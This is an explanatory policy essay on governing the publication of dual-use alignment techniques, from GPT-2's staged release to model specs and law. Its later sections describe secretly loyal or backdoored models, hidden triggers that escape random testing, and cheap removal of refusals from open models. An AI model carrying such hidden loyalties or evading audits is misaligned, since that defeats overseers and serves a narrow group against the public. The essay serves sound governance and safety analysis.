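The US policy of July 2026 exempts most computational biology, and no similar US policy covers papers on AI methods. AI researchers have devised their own checks. They have delayed releasing a model, asked authors to describe the possible harms of their papers, and kept some results secret. They mostly worried that people would misuse a capable model, or that publishing would help others build powerful AI sooner. They rarely asked whether someone could use an alignment technique to instil a harmful goal.

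### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained four versions, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. It published a paper about them but released only the smallest. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the other three over nine months so that it could study the risks of each size before releasing the next.

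| Month in 2019 | Largest version released | What other groups had done |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | |
| May | 355 million | The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington announced a similar model, Grover, and held back its larger versions |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion weights |
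| November | 1.5 billion | Two students had published a copy of the largest version |

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic language researchers were largely critical of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get attention. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

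OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* noted in August that nobody had yet published a model of the largest size. Two master's students at Brown University soon published one. They had never worked on language models before, according to *OpenGPT-2* by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues. They adapted Grover's code, and Google provided about $50,000 worth of computing. On most tests their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They had tried several times to ask OpenAI's researchers about details, without success. Solaiman and colleagues write that OpenAI mostly couldn't find out how far other groups had got. Another student, Connor Leahy in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish his model, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

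During the delay, OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions of GPT-2. A Cornell University group found that people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions, and obtained propaganda for all four. This was a small demonstration of goal-neutrality, because the same method served opposing ideologies.

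OpenAI also monitored online forums, where it saw people discuss misusing GPT-2. They seemed to lack the skill, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had written code to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* concluded in November that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This doesn't show that the delay prevented any harm, because GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. OpenAI also acknowledged that it couldn't observe skilled groups such as governments, several of which had experimented with the model. Governments and large companies, which don't announce their plans on public forums, are also the most likely to use alignment techniques for political control.

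The protection from GPT-2's staged release would have worn off in any case as training became cheaper. Willison (2026) posted a calculation that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and that a slightly better model can now be trained for about $73. A leak can end a staged release much sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, and how someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

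Solaiman and colleagues thought staged release mainly affected people with low or moderate skills. They recommended better communication between laboratories, and a system that would vet researchers once and then give them access to several models. Staged release works less well for an alignment technique than for a model. OpenAI could publish a paper on GPT-2 and still withhold the largest model, because the model was a file that cost money to recreate. A paper on an alignment technique describes the steps that make up the technique, which leaves little to withhold.

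### When publication helps attackers

The Brown students argued that releasing their model would help people defend against machine-written text. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) noticed that both sides of the GPT-2 dispute took their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied, as security researchers often do, that attackers would build the tools anyway and that defenders needed to study them.

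Those replies make sense for software, where a programmer can often fix a flaw completely within weeks and send the fix to every user in an automatic update. Other fields often lack such easy remedies. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

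Shevlane and Dafoe therefore ask how each side could use the knowledge. A paper gives attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to apply it. The people who gain most are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". To use invented figures, suppose a paper raises a hobbyist's chance of building a harmful system from 0% to 1%, a medium-sized company's from 10% to 70%, and a leading laboratory's from 90% to 95%. The company gains by far the most, even though the laboratory remains the most capable.

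Who benefits also depends on which part of the work researchers release. A new idea mainly helps experts who couldn't quite have thought of it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

The same questions apply to defenders, along with some others. Will more people work on a defence once they know of the danger? Does an effective defence exist? How hard is it to get everyone to adopt it?

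Shevlane and Dafoe think AI compares badly with software on these last points, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People can't easily stop recognising one another by voice, and a system that checked every call for fake voices would require surveillance and raise false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to catch at least 99.9%.

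They tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI research. They consider only security, so the other benefits of publishing could still outweigh this harm. They also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same result. Instead, they argue, researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That principle is good for setting a shared policy but less helpful to a laboratory acting alone. If competitors are certain to publish within a month, a laboratory that waits loses credit and protects people for only that month.

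### Applying the argument to constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a method in which a model revises and judges answers using written principles. The paper is a useful test because it can help reduce one harm and contribute to another. The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's questions to both harms.

| Question | A ruler wants a chatbot that favours the regime | A user wants a chatbot's help with a weapon |
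|---|---|---|
| Would the attacker have the method anyway? | Probably, with a leading AI company's help, but perhaps not otherwise | The user has no use for a training method if the company runs the model |
| Can the attacker apply it? | Yes, with a model's weights, computing power and skilled staff | Only by looking for gaps in the model's training |
| Who defends against the harm? | Users, journalists and outside auditors | The company that trains the model |
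| How much does the paper help them? | A little, by showing them what to look for | A lot, because it explains how to train refusals |
| How hard is the defence to spread? | Users have to recognise the bias and find another chatbot | One training run protects every conversation on the company's servers |

Publication seems to favour attackers when the misuse is political control. A detailed paper would give a ministry or medium-sized company that can train an existing open model, but has no alignment researchers, much of the expertise it lacks. Defenders gain much less, since a user who understands constitutional AI still can't see which principles a company used.

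Publishing a method for training models to refuse dangerous requests helps defenders more than attackers, because other companies can use it on their own models. This advantage shrinks if a company releases its model's weights, because users can then train the model to stop refusing.

Whether publishing the paper was a good decision depends on how one compares these harms. A reviewer who considered only chatbots that help build weapons would have approved it easily, while one who considered only authoritarian governments might have hesitated. Withholding the researchers' 16 principles would not have solved the problem, because a government would write its own. The procedure is the part a government would find useful, and other developers need it to make their models safer.

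### Impact statements

Asking authors to consider misuse is a milder measure than withholding a paper. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to discuss its broader impact, including negative consequences for society. Peer reviewers could also refer a paper to ethics reviewers. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the conference released little information about rejections on ethical grounds, so it's hard to tell how much the statements affected decisions.

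Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers in *AI Ethics Statements*. The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.

About 10% of papers effectively declined to provide a statement. The rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation, but only 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. The conference had told authors that they could write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or general enough that they foresaw no particular application. This exempts some of the work that most needs thought, because a method general enough to serve any goal could serve a bad one.

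Authors also tended to emphasise the good. Their statements averaged 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative", and words for strengths appeared more than twice as often as words for limitations. Ashurst and colleagues call these word counts a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any of the words counted. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times in all the statements, so at most 6% of them used it, while "privacy" appeared 403 times. Authors can discuss misuse in other words, but these counts suggest they thought more often about familiar ethical topics than about deliberate wrongdoers.

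In a separate survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the required statement, and nearly half had spent less than one. Some valued the chance to reflect, and 16% asked for outside help. But the conference set no standard of quality and gave authors little reason to make an effort. With only one year of data, it's hard to know whether clearer instructions would have produced better statements.

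In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which is still compulsory according to its handbook for authors (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors no longer need a section on broader impacts, though they should consider possible harms and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. That discussion now counts towards the nine-page limit, which leaves less space for the results.

The handbook also includes a code of ethics, which asks for safeguards when authors release models with a high risk of misuse and strongly discourages any work that "could be used to deny people rights" such as free speech. Taken literally, the second provision would cover RLHF, constitutional AI and most of the other techniques that Chinese companies use to make chatbots comply with censorship rules. A rule that broad is little help to reviewers deciding which alignment papers deserve a closer look.

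ICML, another leading conference, still requires impact statements. But in its 2026 instructions, which Ball and Hackemann quote, ICML tells authors that "substantial discussion is not required" and a stock statement is enough when the consequences of their work are well established in machine learning. ICML doesn't count the statement towards its page limit, so a lack of space can't explain this. Ball and Hackemann object that the instruction encourages superficial answers, but acknowledge that ICML also asks authors to consider particular risks. They cite interviews in which computer scientists agreed that they should think about unintended consequences but said they rarely did, partly because their field rewards speed.

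ICML reviewers can flag a paper for inappropriate applications, including human rights concerns. The guidance gives weapons as an example of work directly connected to human rights. A general alignment technique is less directly connected, so a reviewer could easily conclude that the category doesn't apply.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose that every technical alignment paper should assess whether its technique would help malicious people. Researchers might answer this specific question better than a general one about "broader impact", but even a frank answer may change little. Bai and colleagues, for example, were open about the risk of misuse and still published constitutional AI.

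### Alignment groups that kept their work private

A few alignment groups went further than the conferences and stopped publishing some of their research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in California, was one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of superhuman AI. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its director, Nate Soares, announced that new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result private unless they specifically decided to release it.

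MIRI feared that a better understanding of how intelligent systems work would help others build them sooner. It was much less concerned that someone would use its methods to give a system bad goals. It also hoped that its researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to worry about whether each idea was safe to share.

The policy's effect is hard to judge. In late 2020, MIRI announced that the research programme had largely failed and would no longer be its focus. Secrecy may have been useful if the research contained dangerous insights, but nobody outside MIRI can check whether it did. Other researchers also lost the chance to find errors while the work was under way, or to learn from its failure.

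Connor Leahy, the student who had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, later co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company in London that published an information-hazard policy in 2022. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues describe the policy's three categories in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, without naming the company. Staff could share "secret" information only with specific people, "private" information with a defined group, and "public" information with anyone. Employees learned only what they needed for their own work.

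Conjecture's main fear was also that its findings would speed up AI capabilities. A need-to-know rule makes leaks less likely and is more flexible than MIRI's default, because each project can have its own set of readers. But colleagues may not notice an error or a connection between two projects. There is no public count of what Conjecture withheld, so neither the benefit nor the drawback is measurable.

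In 2023, the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed the same problem for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In their post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, they weighed how much such work helps alignment against how much it helps people build more capable models. They had some reason for concern, because in 2022 Stanford researchers had designed a new type of language model, H3, partly by testing whether it could do a task that interpretability researchers had identified as important.

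Hobbhahn and Chan found no single answer for the whole field. They suggested publishing work widely if it was unlikely to advance capabilities, and showing riskier work to a few trusted people first. This is a sensible way to limit delay, but someone still has to predict which findings will help advance capabilities.

The test also doesn't address the problem with steering. The honesty direction that Zou and colleagues published later in 2023 may do little to make models more capable, so their paper would pass easily, even though the method can be reversed to make a model less honest.

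The larger laboratories have also become more secretive, mostly about capabilities. Wasil and colleagues report that Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. The same year, OpenAI released GPT-4 without describing its size, data or training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month delay for strategically important papers on generative AI, largely to protect its competitive position.

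Alignment techniques have mostly remained public, including Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's research on persistent beneficial traits, both from 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has said it keeps details of its testing methods confidential to prevent anyone from gaming the tests. But its researchers Africa and Mani published their study of consistency training. That was probably the right decision, since developers already used the method and needed to know its risks. Still, these examples suggest that laboratories treat alignment as the part of their work that is safe to share.

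### Review boards inside laboratories

Wasil and colleagues propose a more formal system. They reviewed how biology, computer security and nuclear research handle sensitive information, and recommended that each AI laboratory set up a "catastrophic risk review board". It would work as follows:

1. Researchers contact the board early, ideally while planning a project and before any large training run.
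2. When a paper is ready, about five volunteers from the laboratory's technical safety, governance and security teams read the abstract and skim the rest. They exempt most papers at this point.
3. For the remaining papers, the researchers complete a questionnaire about misuse, long-term risks, competition between laboratories and alternatives to full publication.
4. The board recommends publishing the paper, withholding it or leaving out certain details.
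5. The laboratory's leaders decide, unless they have given the board binding power.

A board's workload would be manageable, because OpenAI's website listed only 18 publications for 2022, and Wasil and colleagues expected a board to give just three to ten decisions a full review. They suggested a deadline of about two weeks to avoid long delays. Early contact is the most valuable part of the plan because it would let a board influence the research itself, which the NSABB couldn't do with the bird flu papers.

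They also propose a way for researchers to get credit for work they withhold. A team would store a dated copy of its paper in an encrypted archive and release it once another group published a similar result, or after a set period. The physicist Robert Hooke similarly announced his law of springs as an anagram in the seventeenth century. Researchers would lose less by waiting if they used the archive, though a team that publishes second would probably still have to share the credit.

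Wasil and colleagues recognise several weaknesses. Board members might fear retaliation if they oppose a paper their bosses want to publish. Researchers could treat the questionnaire as a formality, or use it to justify a decision they had already made. A laboratory could also set up a board and ignore it. The board is supposed to consider the company's interests as well as catastrophic risks, so a company could withhold a commercially valuable result and call it dangerous.

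When reviewing alignment techniques, the members from the technical safety team would often be judging work by close colleagues, and they might assume that safety research is safe to publish. Wasil and colleagues suggest that researchers could appeal a delayed release by showing that publication would benefit safety research enough to outweigh the risks. Researchers could plausibly argue this for almost every alignment paper.

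The board would also answer to the people who choose the model's goals. If a company's owner wanted its chatbot to favour certain politicians, employees could use existing techniques without publishing anything, so the board would have no paper to review. Even if the board discovered the plan, it would usually respond by making a recommendation to the same owner.

An outside board would be more independent. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model, so that auditors needn't fear losing access if they report something unflattering. Wasil and colleagues also think an external organisation could eventually run the reviews. But outside reviewers would have to read unpublished work, and each extra reader increases the chance of a leak. Solaiman and colleagues had already noticed this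 tradeoff when choosing partners to study GPT-2.

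## Rules on whose goals a model may serve

Publication review and funding rules are meant to keep dangerous methods from spreading. The main alternative is to leave alignment techniques open to everyone and regulate the goals that people give to models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that how to align a system with certain values is a separate question from which values it should have, and this alternative relies on that distinction. Research on RLHF concerns only the first question. A government could therefore leave that research unrestricted and still forbid a company to train a chatbot that secretly favours its owner.

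A rule on whose goals a model may serve is hard to apply unless the company has stated publicly how its model should behave. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a biased answer is a mistake, a policy or sabotage. Anthropic publishes its constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists a global takeover by a group of humans among the outcomes the company would consider most catastrophic, and it includes "Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself" among the people who might attempt one. It also sets hard constraints that no instruction can override. One of them forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy.

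In the past, people trying to seize power needed many others to cooperate, and they failed if enough soldiers and officials refused. Anthropic reasons that AI systems could remove this check by doing the work of those soldiers and officials. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such attempts, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

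People also seek power in ordinary ways, such as running for office or starting a company, so Claude has to judge whether an attempt is legitimate. Anthropic asks it to consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Helping a candidate with a speech easily passes all three tests, while helping one secretly remove opponents' supporters from the electoral roll fails all three.

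A harder case is a president who asks Claude for a decree postponing an election during a war. Some countries' laws allow this, and Claude can't hold a hearing to find out whether the emergency is real. The hard constraints apply only to flagrant cases, so the outcome here would depend on Claude's judgement.

Anthropic also limits what Claude may do after refusing. Claude should not lie, sabotage work or resist retraining, even if it has strong evidence that the wrong people have taken control of it. These limits keep Claude corrigible, but they also mean the constitution offers less protection against an executive who can change Claude's weights than against one who can only give it instructions.

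The online copy of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies to the main models available to the general public, and notes that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. This exception matters because a government or an army may well want a specialised model.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the "red-line principles" unchanged.

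OpenAI commits in its *Model Spec* (2025) that nobody should ever use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or other severe harms. It also promises not to let anyone use them to manipulate people on a large scale or erode participation in civic life. These commitments apply wherever OpenAI deploys its models, so they should cover the company's own conduct. But they don't name OpenAI as a possible offender, whereas Anthropic's constitution does name Anthropic.

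In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also commits never to use system messages to make ChatGPT intentionally less objective, which would rule out something like the Grok changes. This commitment applies to OpenAI's own products. OpenAI encourages other companies that build on its models to follow its extra principles for consumer products, but does not require them to.

When instructions conflict, the model follows a chain of command: OpenAI's fixed rules, then its adjustable ones, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, and then the user's. For example, a fixed rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports the company's summary, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work.

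OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. In the 2026 version, a model that thinks someone is making a mistake should point out what they may have overlooked and then let them decide. According to Mowshowitz, the model should also support human oversight and report any evidence that someone has compromised it. Such a report could expose an engineer who had tampered with training, but it would do little good if it went to the person responsible.

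Anthropic relies more on Claude's own judgement, while OpenAI relies more on rules that people can read and debate. Anthropic's approach is riskier if training gives Claude the wrong values, and OpenAI's is riskier if its leaders change the rules or decide to ignore them.

Both companies can rewrite their documents. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic promise to consult Amanda Askell, a philosopher who worked on the constitution, and the latest Claude Opus model before changing the constitution, and to say so publicly if it overrides either of them. This would make it harder to change the constitution quietly, though neither Askell nor Claude would have a veto.

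### Checking a model against the document

A model can depart from its published rules even if the company is honest. OpenAI says training may lag behind a new version of the Spec, teach something by accident, or miss an unusual situation. The model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, reports that OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow the Spec's October version. A single violation is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, and a dishonest company could pass off a deliberate bias as a training error.

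In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released a set of tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). The tests try to cover as many of the Spec's provisions as possible with a small number of examples. Outsiders can also use an earlier set of test prompts that OpenAI published with the Spec's source text. Anthropic promises to disclose where Claude's behaviour differs from what the company intended, for instance in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models.

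Outsiders could test a chatbot without relying on the company's own tests, by asking it the same questions about its owner and about a competitor and comparing the answers. This works well for a bias that appears often. If a model gives a slanted answer to one in 1,000 relevant questions, 3,000 randomly chosen questions have a 95% chance of producing at least one slanted answer. But if the model changes its behaviour only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, and that phrase would turn up in one random prompt in a billion, a million random prompts would have only a 0.1% chance of including it.

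Testers may also be studying a different version of a model from the one they need to test. OpenAI notes that developers who use its models may not know what its system messages contain, or even that they exist. A company could use the same weights to give the public a neutral chatbot and a ministry a partisan one.

Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* suggests asking whether publishing a rule would help society agree on a standard or enforce it. A ban on hidden loyalties is easy to agree on, since almost nobody will openly defend them, but enforcing it is harder because that requires much more access than a chat window provides.

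### Secretly loyal models

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the best-known case for guarding against secret loyalties in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A secretly loyal model appears to follow its published rules but works to give a particular person or group more power. Alignment techniques would make this possible because they could be used to instil the loyalty and keep it from fading during later training.

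They argue that a company's chief executive, a few employees or a foreign intelligence service could plant such a loyalty. If AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to them. The plotters could then wait until governments and armies depended on these systems. The plot could start with very few people and spread as the loyalty was copied, whereas an ordinary conspiracy has to recruit many people, any of whom might talk.

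No one is known to have used a secretly loyal AI system in a coup, and doing so would require AI that is much more capable and more widely trusted than today's. But planting a hidden behaviour doesn't require such advanced systems, and experiments have shown that some hidden behaviours can survive ordinary safety training.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several safeguards:

- Developers should publish rules that forbid their models to help with a coup, and apply those rules to their own leaders as well as to customers.
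- Developers should have their models audited for secret loyalties, and keep their security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with training.
- They should share information about what their most powerful systems can do, and give several independent groups access to them.
- Governments should require these protections, and make sure that AI systems in the state and the military obey the law instead of individual leaders.

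A ban on using AI for coups would do little if a chief executive could use an internal copy without safety training, or if one engineer could change the training data unnoticed. As an invented example, suppose each of three engineers independently has a 10% chance of going along with a plot. If one particular engineer can carry it out alone, the chance of agreement is 10%, but if all three must approve every change, it is 0.1%. The three would be much more likely to agree if the plotter were an owner who had hand-picked them for their loyalty.

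Researchers have practised auditing by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking others to find it. Auditors have sometimes succeeded, and access to the training data or the model's internal activity can make the goal much easier to find than conversation alone does. AI agents can now do some of the searching. These results are encouraging, but auditors in these exercises usually know there may be a hidden goal, and it may be cruder than one a capable attacker would plant. An audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model has no secret loyalty.

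### Ball and Hackemann's remedies

Ball and Hackemann are concerned mainly with censorship and manipulation, which should be easier to detect than a loyalty that affects a model's behavior only during a coup. They propose disclosure, standard tests, competition and better public education. All of these could restrain a company, but each works differently when the state chooses the goal.

Under their disclosure proposal, developers would release their alignment policies, methods, data and details of their models' internals, at least to independent auditors. Auditors could then look for annotators chosen for their politics, or an instruction to protect the owner's reputation. Where the state sets the goal, the auditors might work for the state, and disclosure would help the state check that companies were obeying, as China's security assessments already do.

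Ball and Hackemann recognise that disclosure laws can't reach a developer in another country or restrain a malicious state. They therefore want standard tests that outsiders can run without the developer's help. Existing tests of censorship tend to cover a narrow subject, such as Chinese censorship or what models leave out about historical figures. Many tests of political bias cover only one country or only the difference between left and right. Ball and Hackemann want tests that cover the whole world, are updated as politics changes, and also check for authoritarian tendencies.

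This remedy works best against a state. Researchers abroad can test any state-approved chatbot they can access, and they can test an open model even without the government's permission. They could show, for example, that a chatbot discusses protests in other countries but not in its own. The results would help foreign companies decide whether to use the model. They would help citizens at home less, because those citizens may never see the results and may not have another chatbot to switch to.

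A test also needs an agreed list of what a model ought to reveal. A well-documented massacre is easy to include, but it's harder to decide how a neutral model should describe a disputed border. Developers could train their models on any published questions, so testers would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

Competition is supposed to give users alternatives. Ball and Hackemann compare chatbots to newspapers, none of which is completely neutral, and argue that variety offers better protection than any single model could. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, also argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this view, but the view is reasonable where the danger comes from a single owner. Someone who disliked Grok's answers could switch to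 another chatbot in a minute.

Competition offers much less protection from a government that can ban foreign models and impose the same rules on every domestic one. Competition can even spread a government's rules abroad. Ball and Hackemann warn that a company that wants to sell in a strict but lucrative market may apply that market's restrictions to everyone, because a separate model for each country costs more. In its red lines, OpenAI promises that adapting ChatGPT to a particular place will not override its more important rules, except where the law requires it. It also promises to be open about significant changes of this kind, especially if they affect human rights, so users in a repressive country would at least learn that the law had changed their chatbot's answers.

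### What existing law requires

Ball and Hackemann propose extending the European Union's AI Act, which comes closest to the disclosure they want. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to document how they trained them, including what they designed the models to optimise for, their main design choices, and where the data came from. For the most powerful models, they must also describe any alignment and fine-tuning.

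Regulators can request this documentation, but the public is entitled only to a summary of the training content. A developer who had planted a secret loyalty would probably not document it, but would then have to give regulators false or incomplete information, which can be fined under the Act. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where a secret loyalty might do the most damage.

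The United States has set rules through federal purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, including about what is uncertain, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can help show that it complies by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

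In principle, the order is meant to address the same problem as this approach, values that a developer has hidden from users. But its main example of a forbidden ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration opposes. Another president could keep the procedure and name a different ideology. Ball and Hackemann cite the pressure on companies to remove instructions about diversity as a sign that democratic governments also try to shape models to suit their politics. The order covers only federal purchases, but a company might prefer to sell everyone the model it has adjusted for the government.

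US and EU law restrain different people. Ball and Hackemann think the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering chatbots to censor, but that the right to free speech might partly protect an owner who makes a chatbot manipulative. A US law against changes like Grok's could therefore fail in court. The EU has more power over companies, but its rules depend on regulators and courts being independent of whoever is in government.

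### When a government won't accept the rules

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in March. Some early court rulings favoured the company and others favoured the government.

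OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's announcement and said it kept similar limits. This shows another weakness of competition as a safeguard, because a government that dislikes one company's rules can look for another supplier. The dispute was about contract terms, not about what Anthropic trains Claude to value, but a company that resists a government over contract terms could face the same pressure over its model's goals.

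One objection to rules on goals is that they constrain only people who are willing to follow them. How serious this is depends on who chooses the goal.

| Who chooses the goal | What rules can do |
|---|---|
| An employee acting alone | A good deal, because the employer also wants to stop the tampering |
| A company's owner | Something, through audits, fines and staff who report violations |
| A government that obeys its courts | Something, through lawsuits, legislatures and limits in contracts |
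| A government that controls its courts | Very little at home, though foreign testers can expose the bias |
| Someone who has downloaded a model's weights | Almost nothing, unless the law can identify and reach them |

For the first three, a rule can help even if the wrongdoer never intended to follow it. Once a company has published a promise that its model serves no hidden interest, an engineer ordered to break it knows that the order is improper and can show the promise to a journalist or a judge. The company might also be liable for deceiving its customers. The owner then has to persuade more people to stay silent, an obstacle that has often defeated human coups.

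The last two rows show a gap in these rules. Restricting research wouldn't close it for existing techniques, because RLHF and constitutional AI are already public and a government that ignores rules about goals can use them as they are. Restrictions could help with new techniques, because even that government can't use a method it doesn't have.

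## Which biosecurity tools would work on alignment research

To keep a new technique from people who would misuse it, someone has to recognise that it is dangerous and control who gets it. Biologists have been trying to do this since 2001. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that past work on dual-use biology should guide the testing of AI models trained on biological data. They would test for capabilities, such as designing a virus that spreads more easily, instead of working from a list of pathogens. They would start with capabilities that could cause a pandemic, and run the tests before a developer releases the model. They acknowledge that restricting scientific information faces serious legal and practical problems, so they want a narrow approach.

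This advice makes sense for biological models because an altered virus is dangerous whether a person or a program designed it, so biologists' categories for laboratory experiments still apply. Alignment techniques have no such categories, and they differ from pathogen research in other ways that affect which tools would work.

### Naming a dangerous result in advance

A virologist can say before an experiment what a dangerous result would look like. A bird flu virus that spreads through the air between mammals is dangerous no matter who made it. Biologists still disagree about particular cases. The NSABB split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's paper, but its members were mostly arguing about what the virus could do.

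A comparable result for an alignment technique might be that a model keeps its goals through later training. Whether this is good or bad depends on the goals. A research proposal describes the goals the researchers will use in their tests, but it can't describe the goals other people will use after reading the paper.

Reviewers could name some dangerous results in advance, such as a model that keeps auditors from learning whose interests it serves, or a cheap way to remove safeguards from most open models. The second description would cover the steering method that erases refusals. Neither description would cover RLHF or constitutional AI, which companies can use for censorship without hiding anything from an auditor or removing a safeguard.

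### Outsiders and owners

The NSABB worried that someone would read the H5N1 papers and copy the virus. It had little reason to fear the universities that did the work, and the current US procedure still relies on researchers and their institutions to report dangerous projects.

Biology has had dangerous insiders too. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before any trial. The Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for about two decades after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Journal reviews and American funding rules could not have stopped the Soviet programme.

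Insiders are a much larger part of the problem with alignment techniques than in biosecurity. A user who wants help with a weapon is an outsider whom the company running the model usually wants to stop. But a chatbot that favours its owner or a ruling party does what the people in charge want. Having an institution certify its own research works reasonably well against outsiders, but when the risk is political control, it may put the people likely to misuse the research in charge of reviewing it.

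### What a government can lock up or refuse to fund

Someone who reads a paper about a dangerous virus still needs a laboratory, materials and considerable skill. Governments can control samples and inspect laboratories, so publication review is only one of several barriers.

Using an alignment technique also requires a model's weights and the computers to train it. Anyone can download the weights of many good models, and removing safeguards from one has cost as little as a few hundred dollars. The most powerful models are easier to protect because only a few companies have their weights. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends keeping malicious people away from large computing clusters and limiting the open release of the most powerful models. These measures restrict which models people can apply a technique to, so they can work even if the technique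 is public.

Funding is another difference between the two fields. NIH had influence over a Dutch laboratory because it paid for the research. OpenAI developed InstructGPT and Anthropic developed constitutional AI, so no agency had a government grant to attach conditions to. Governments do fund some alignment research, and Guest and colleagues cite programmes at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and at ARIA, a British research agency.

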